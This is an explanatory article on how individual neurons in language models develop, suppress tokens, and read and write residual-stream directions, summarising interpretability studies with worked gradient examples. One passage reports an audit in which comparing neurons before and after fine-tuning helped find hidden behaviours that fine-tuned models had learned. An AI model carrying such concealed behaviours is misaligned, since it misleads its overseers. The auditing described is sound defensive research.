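A neuron's final weights show which inputs it responds to and what it outputs, and therefore what training eventually reinforced, but not how the neuron developed. A neuron that responds to mentions of the Titanic might have started with a slight preference for ships, or it might have begun responding to the Titanic only late in training, after other neurons had stopped. In the code model that Wilam studied, most of the neurons that responded strongly to a piece of syntax early in training were no longer among the strongest responders to it at the end.

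The cause of a mixed neuron is just as hard to trace, because it can be a shortage of neurons, an accident of the starting weights or the neuron's growth into related concepts. Bricken and colleagues describe a further cause, which doesn't require superposition. Suppose a model has a single neuron that is either on or off, and the text contains four equally common features, A to D, that never occur together and each predict a different next token.

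| The neuron fires on | What the model can predict | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| A only | A exactly; otherwise B, C or D with equal probability | ¾ log 3 ≈ 0.82 |
| A and B | A or B; otherwise C or D | log 2 ≈ 0.69 |

The mixed neuron gives the lower loss, so gradient descent can push the model toward it. Consistent with this, Bricken and colleagues found that neurons could still be polysemantic in models that allowed only one neuron to be active at a time. Researchers cannot tell which of the causes made a neuron fire on both A and B just from seeing that it does.

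Some apparent specialization does not come from training. Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the weights of their trained transformer and trained a dictionary on the result. Many of its features responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature". These must come from the text and the way the model receives it, since the shuffled weights contained nothing learned. The other features fired on seemingly arbitrary sets of contexts, unlike those of the trained model. A response to a single token is therefore weak evidence of learning compared with a response to a concept that many words can express.

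Feucht and colleagues, cited by Shabalin and Piotrowski, traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in one layer. These neurons organize numbers by periodic waves, much as the neurons in small modular-addition networks do. When Shabalin and Piotrowski removed the contributions of the matching transcoder features, accuracy on addition fell from 94.3% to 30.6%. The language model therefore relies on a similar solution, but it may not have learned it through the same competition between frequencies.

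Comparing two saved versions of a model reveals more about training than either version alone. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared each neuron before and after fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose. The fine-tuned models had learned hidden behaviors, and the comparison helped an auditor find them. Fine-tuning had largely reused functions that neurons had from pre-training, so even a neuron that is essential to a new behavior may have acquired its function long before the behavior appeared.

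## Neurons that lower the probability of tokens and concepts

A neuron can make a token less likely by producing an output that lowers the token's score, and ordinary next-token prediction trains neurons to do this. At every training step, the loss pushes down the score of each wrong token in proportion to the probability the model gave it. Trained models contain neurons that lower the scores of particular tokens, mostly in the last few layers, and neurons whose output opposes the direction they read. Researchers know less about how these neurons affect predictions or how they develop.

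### What the loss teaches a write vector

With the cross-entropy loss, gradient descent pushes the score of each token j by an amount proportional to

y_j − p_j

Here p_j is the probability the model gave to token j, and y_j is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. Take a neuron in the last layer, and suppose that each token's score is the component of the residual stream along a direction u_j. Suppose also that these directions are perpendicular and have length 1, and that no normalization comes before the scores. One example then changes the write vector of a neuron with activation a by

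Δw_out = η a Σ_j (y_j − p_j) u_j

The table shows this calculation for three tokens, an activation of 2 and a learning rate of 0.1. The last column gives the probabilities if the same input appears again and nothing else has changed.

| Token | Probability | Push on the score | Change in the write vector | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.6 | +0.4 | +0.08 | 0.66 |
| B | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.06 | 0.25 |
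| C | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.02 | 0.09 |

The write vector turns against both wrong tokens, and three times as strongly against B, the likelier one.

Over many examples, these changes partly cancel, because a token that is wrong in one passage is right in another. Suppose a neuron fires equally strongly on a set of passages where the model gives B a probability of 50%, but B follows in only 40% of them. The average push on B is then −0.1, so the neuron learns to lower B's probability until the overestimate is gone.

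Training also changes the read vector. If the write vector points directly away from B and p_B is 0.3, the gradient raises the neuron's activation in proportion to 0.3 when B is wrong and lowers it in proportion to 0.7 when B is right. The read vector therefore turns towards inputs on which B is plausible but usually wrong.

When a gated neuron's activation is negative, training changes its write vector in the opposite direction. The neuron also subtracts the vector instead of adding it, so the change affects the scores in the same way as it would with a positive activation. A write vector that points towards B can therefore belong to a neuron that makes B less likely.

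Real models are more complicated than this calculation. Token directions overlap, so a neuron that writes against "again" also lowers the scores of similar tokens. Normalization makes every neuron affect all scores a little. In earlier layers, the gradient also depends on what later layers do with the vector a neuron writes. Still, the calculation shows that suppression needs no special training objective. This suppression also differs from the cancellation in modular addition, where unwanted scores disappear only when the outputs of many neurons are summed.

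### Suppression neurons in the last layers

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) described suppression neurons in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, a study of neurons that recur in separately trained models. They compared five copies of GPT-2 medium trained from different random weights. For each neuron in one copy, they found the neuron in each other copy whose activations correlated most closely with it over 100 million tokens, then subtracted the correlation that random mixtures of neurons achieved. They called a neuron universal if the difference was more than 0.5, and only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons qualified. In the later layers, almost all universal neurons clearly affected particular groups of tokens.

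To measure such effects, the researchers multiplied each write vector by the model's output matrix, which gives the neuron's direct effect on the score of every token. A prediction neuron strongly raises the scores of a few related tokens and leaves most others nearly unchanged, while a suppression neuron strongly lowers the scores of a few related tokens. One suppression neuron lowers the scores of tokens that contain an opening parenthesis, and another lowers the scores of numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years.

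Prediction neurons became more common from about the middle of the network onwards, and the balance shifted suddenly towards suppression neurons in the last few layers. The pattern was the same in all five copies and much the same in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found similar stages in looped transformers, which run the same block of layers several times. In most of these models, the prediction and suppression neurons were in the final layers, which run only once.

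The neurons that suppress years fire far more often when the next token is a year. Gradient descent can favor such neurons when the rest of the model overestimates years. Suppose it gives years a probability of 50% in passages where they follow 40% of the time. A suppression neuron that fires there will often lower the score of the correct answer, but it still improves the average prediction. Because years are much rarer elsewhere, the neuron's activity correlates with them. Gurnee and colleagues similarly suggest that suppression neurons fire when a token from their set is plausible but not certain, and that several prediction and suppression neurons together give a better estimate than one. Confirming this would require removing the suppression neurons and checking whether the model then overestimates years.

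The late position of these neurons makes sense because a neuron can correct an overestimate only if the residual stream already contains information about which tokens are likely, and that information is most complete near the end of the network. Suppression may similarly depend on what the network has already learned during training, since it developed after copying in the attention heads that Dahiya and Blondin studied.

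Some last-layer neurons reduce the model's confidence without targeting any particular token. Gurnee and colleagues call them entropy neurons. Their write vectors are long but nearly perpendicular to all the token directions, so they mainly lengthen the residual stream. The final normalization then shrinks everything else in it, including the parts that determine the token scores. If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, halving the scores lowers the first token's probability from 0.67 to 0.51 and raises the other two. When the researchers raised one such neuron's activation, the predictions became much less certain, but the correct token's rank hardly changed.

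### Early neurons that write against their own token

Neurons in early layers also write against tokens, where this may serve a different purpose. In *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023), Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis studied ReLU-based OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They looked for token detectors, neurons that respond to one to five tokens regardless of context. A neuron had to fire at least 95% of the time when one of its tokens appeared, and those tokens had to account for at least 95% of its activity. The largest model had 5,351 such neurons. Each neuron's tokens were usually variants of one word, such as "weather" and "Weather".

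The "weather" neuron promotes "patterns" and "conditions", which often follow "weather", and its write vector points away from "weather" itself. A neuron for "school" likewise promotes "district" and suppresses "school". More than 80% of the token detectors suppressed the tokens that triggered them.

Voita and colleagues interpret this as removing information that the model no longer needs. The residual stream starts with a vector for the current token and has to end with a prediction of the next one. These neurons seem to remove information about the current token explicitly, rather than leaving it to become less noticeable as layers add new information.

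The evidence comes from projecting the write vectors onto the vocabulary, which is less reliable in early layers than in late ones. The projection shows what a vector would do if it reached the output unchanged, but dozens of later layers can process it first. Some models, including GPT-2, also use the same vectors for input and output tokens. In such a model, a write vector that points away from the vector for "weather" could make "weather" less likely as the next word or erase the record that it is the current word, and the projection looks the same in both cases.

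### Comparing what a neuron reads with what it writes

A more general approach is to compare a neuron's read and write vectors without translating either into tokens. Gerstner and Schütze did this in 2025 for 12 models with gated neurons, including versions of Llama, Gemma, OLMo, Mistral and Qwen.

To see how a gated neuron can remove what it reads, suppose that w_out has length 1 and w_up is exactly −w_out. If the input's component along w_out is c, the neuron adds

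−SiLU(w_gate · x) · c · w_out

When the gate response is positive, the neuron shrinks this component whether c is positive or negative. For example, with c = 2 and a SiLU value of 0.5, it adds −1. But if the gate response is slightly negative and SiLU gives −0.2, the neuron adds 0.4 and strengthens the component. If w_up equals w_out, these signs reverse.

Gerstner and Schütze therefore sorted neurons by two cosine similarities, treating values between −0.5 and 0.5 as no clear relationship. Only the size of the gate's similarity to w_out matters, because reversing both w_up and w_out flips the sign without changing the neuron's behavior. The shares in the table are for all 352,256 neurons in OLMo-7B.

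| Type | w_up and w_out | w_gate and w_out | Share of neurons | Token that the example neuron affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | similar | aligned | 0.07% | "review" |
| Conditional enrichment | similar | unrelated | 34.7% | "well" |
| Depletion | opposed | aligned | 0.24% | "again" |
| Conditional depletion | opposed | unrelated | 3.5% | "these" |
| Proportional change | unrelated | aligned | 6.8% | "when" |
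| Orthogonal output | unrelated | unrelated | 54.6% | "there" |

The "review" neuron strengthens an existing prediction, for example after the description of an e-book. The "well" neuron does the same after "Oh". The "these" neuron promotes its token when the model predicts "today" or "nowadays" but not "these", which is useful because "these days" would also fit. The "when" neuron raises or lowers its token depending on whether the model predicts a word about time, and the "there" neuron responds to phrases such as "here or".

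The gate often does not detect something separate, although the word "conditional" suggests that it does. Even two perpendicular read vectors can each have a similarity of 0.7 to a third direction that lies between them. In the "well" and "these" neurons, both read vectors seem to detect the same concept in different ways, so the neuron responds to a narrower range of inputs.

In all 12 models, w_up and w_out tended to be similar in the early-middle layers and opposed in the last ones. In Llama-3.2-3B, for example, up to half of the neurons in layers 7 to 11 wrote along a direction they read, and most of these by far were conditional enrichment neurons. One proposed explanation is that enrichment neurons add related information, such as "Dublin" when the input concerns Ireland, and depletion neurons later remove information that isn't needed for the prediction.

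### Why depletion is not the same as suppression

A depletion neuron can make a token more likely. If the residual stream contains "minus *again*", a neuron that removes that component raises the score of "again". In OLMo-7B, 187 of the 847 depletion neurons also counted as prediction neurons, and none counted as suppression neurons. Of the model's 410 suppression neurons, only one was a depletion neuron of either kind.

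These counts are uncertain because a gated neuron can add or subtract its write vector, depending on the sign of its activation. Gerstner and Schütze guessed each neuron's usual sign from the angle between its two read vectors, and they warn that the guess is not very trustworthy.

The weights of the "again" neuron suggest that it usually adds "again", but counts from Gerstner and Schütze's GLUScope tool showed that it mostly subtracts the word. The neuron's two read vectors are similar but not identical, so their responses can have opposite signs. For example, if the read vectors were (1, 0) and (0.7, 0.7), an input of (1, −2) would give responses of 1 and −0.7.

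The strongest cases of subtraction often came just before "meanwhile" or "instead". According to the paper, the neuron may keep "again" from competing with these similar words. Gradient descent would produce this behavior, since "again" is a likely wrong token there. The neuron also promotes "again" after words such as "once", so one cannot tell from its weights alone whether it raises or lowers that token more often.

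### Most neurons in some models oppose what they read

In models without gates, neurons appear to write against what they read much more often. In *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (2026), Oh, Ahn and Yu trained transformers with GELU neurons and 29 million to 405 million parameters. For each neuron, they calculated the direction in the residual stream that most increases its activation, averaged it over a sample of text, and took its dot product with the write vector. A negative result means that the neuron writes against the average direction that activates it. In the largest models, this was true of 83% of all neurons and 98.5% of the 16 most strongly coupled neurons in each layer. At initialization, it was true of about half.

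This seems to conflict with the enrichment that Gerstner and Schütze found in early-middle layers. Part of the difference may come from the gates. Increasing w_up · x raises a gated neuron's activation only when SiLU(w_gate · x) is positive. When the gate response is slightly negative, a neuron with similar w_up and w_out weakly reduces the component of x along w_up, even though its weights classify it as an enrichment neuron. In OLMo-7B, Gerstner and Schütze found that the more similar w_up and w_out were, the less often the gate was positive. Enrichment neurons may therefore weakly reduce this component much of the time.

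A neuron that writes against its own read direction usually does not suppress a token. Oh and colleagues found that about seven in ten neurons in their largest models wrote this way and influenced later layers while barely changing the token scores. Only about one in twelve neurons substantially changed the scores, and five sixths of those were in the last quarter of the network. Projecting a write vector onto the vocabulary is therefore informative for only a small minority of neurons, mostly late ones. This weakens the evidence about early token detectors more than the evidence about suppression neurons, although the detectors were found in OPT, a different model, and are an unusual group.

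Even a late neuron's list of suppressed tokens can be hard to interpret. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) studied prompts such as "not in Europe" and found that the tokens feed-forward units promoted most were related to the concept, while those they lowered most were mostly uninterpretable. Attention sometimes suppressed "Europe" directly, but building up the alternative had a larger effect. Some negative entries may just be interference, like the large weight from "IN" to "utions" that Turner and colleagues found had almost no effect.

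### What happens when researchers intervene

A neuron whose weights point against a token may rarely fire, or later neurons may undo its effect. Interventions can test whether the neuron actually lowers the token's probability, but few have targeted suppression or depletion neurons. Gurnee and colleagues intervened on entropy neurons, but identified suppression neurons by their weights and activations. Gerstner and Schütze left ablations of depletion neurons to future work. In a 2026 follow-up, which Oh and colleagues cite, Gerstner and colleagues attribute "outsize influence" to neurons of this kind, now called weakening neurons.

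Oh and colleagues reversed the write vectors of opposed neurons, and the model's output shifted towards common tokens. These neurons therefore help keep predictions from becoming too generic, at least as a group. The result fits the gradient calculation, since common tokens such as "the" often get a high probability but turn out to be wrong. But reversing a vector does more than removing it would, because the neuron then adds what it used to subtract.

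Other experiments removed only part of a write vector. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) divides write vectors into components, each linked to a group of tokens. The researchers had a model generate text from a write vector. Removing one component made its tokens 87% to 90% less frequent in that text, while removing a different component made them 14% to 24% more frequent. This is good evidence that the components carry separate concepts, but the test measured what a model could decode from the vector, not how the neuron affects ordinary predictions.

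A neuron's effect can also depend on which other neurons researchers have removed. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) examined neurons that influence true-or-false verdicts in Gemma-2-9b-it. One neuron in layer 27 normally opposed the model's verdict, with an effect of −2.86 on the score difference between the answers. As the researchers ablated two central neurons more strongly, its effect rose to −0.50, then +2.93 and +4.08, so that it supported the verdict instead. A neuron that seems to suppress an answer in the intact model may therefore do something else in a damaged one, so it is risky to infer its normal role from experiments that remove many neurons at once.

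### How these neurons develop

No published study appears to have followed suppression neurons from the start of training. The two closest studies each leave out something important.

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, tracked universal neurons in five copies of GPT-2 small at 25%, 50% and 75% of training. The share of neurons that were universal rose from 4.7% to 5.7%, and more than 80% of universal neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint. In the last two layers, where one would expect many suppression neurons, more than 90% stayed universal. But the study did not separate suppression neurons from other universal neurons, and its first checkpoint came after a quarter of training, so it could not show how suppression neurons formed.

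Removing the universal neurons also changed predictions far more than removing the others. Nandan and colleagues describe the comparison as removing all non-universal neurons, which would mean that about 95% of the neurons hardly matter. That is implausible, so the size of the difference warrants caution.

Oh and colleagues tracked five GPT-2 training runs from initialization, but they measured opposition between read and write vectors rather than effects on tokens. In each middle layer, the strongest pairs became opposed within a few hundred steps, when their coupling was only a few percent of its final size. The coupling then grew without changing sign. But the tokens associated with these neurons kept changing, so a neuron that becomes opposed early may not suppress the same tokens later.

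The opposition depended on word order in the training text. When the researchers shuffled the tokens but kept their frequencies, the strongest pairs did not become consistently opposed, so the architecture and token frequencies alone do not produce the opposition. The researchers do not determine which property of ordered text is responsible or why training favors opposition.

They also tested whether the read or the write vector adapts to the other. Partway through training, they shuffled the write vectors among the neurons of each layer and continued training. The read vectors barely changed direction, while each write vector moved towards the one its new neuron would have had without the shuffle. This fits the update rule, in which a write vector changes only on inputs where its neuron is active. What a neuron detects therefore largely determines what it learns to write, including which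 tokens it learns to make less likely.

Researchers could study suppression neurons directly using the public Pythia checkpoints. They could identify the neurons at the end of training, trace their write vectors back to the start, and measure at each checkpoint how much the model overestimates the probability of the affected tokens when each neuron is switched off. If the gradient account is right, the overestimate should appear before the neuron begins to suppress those tokens.
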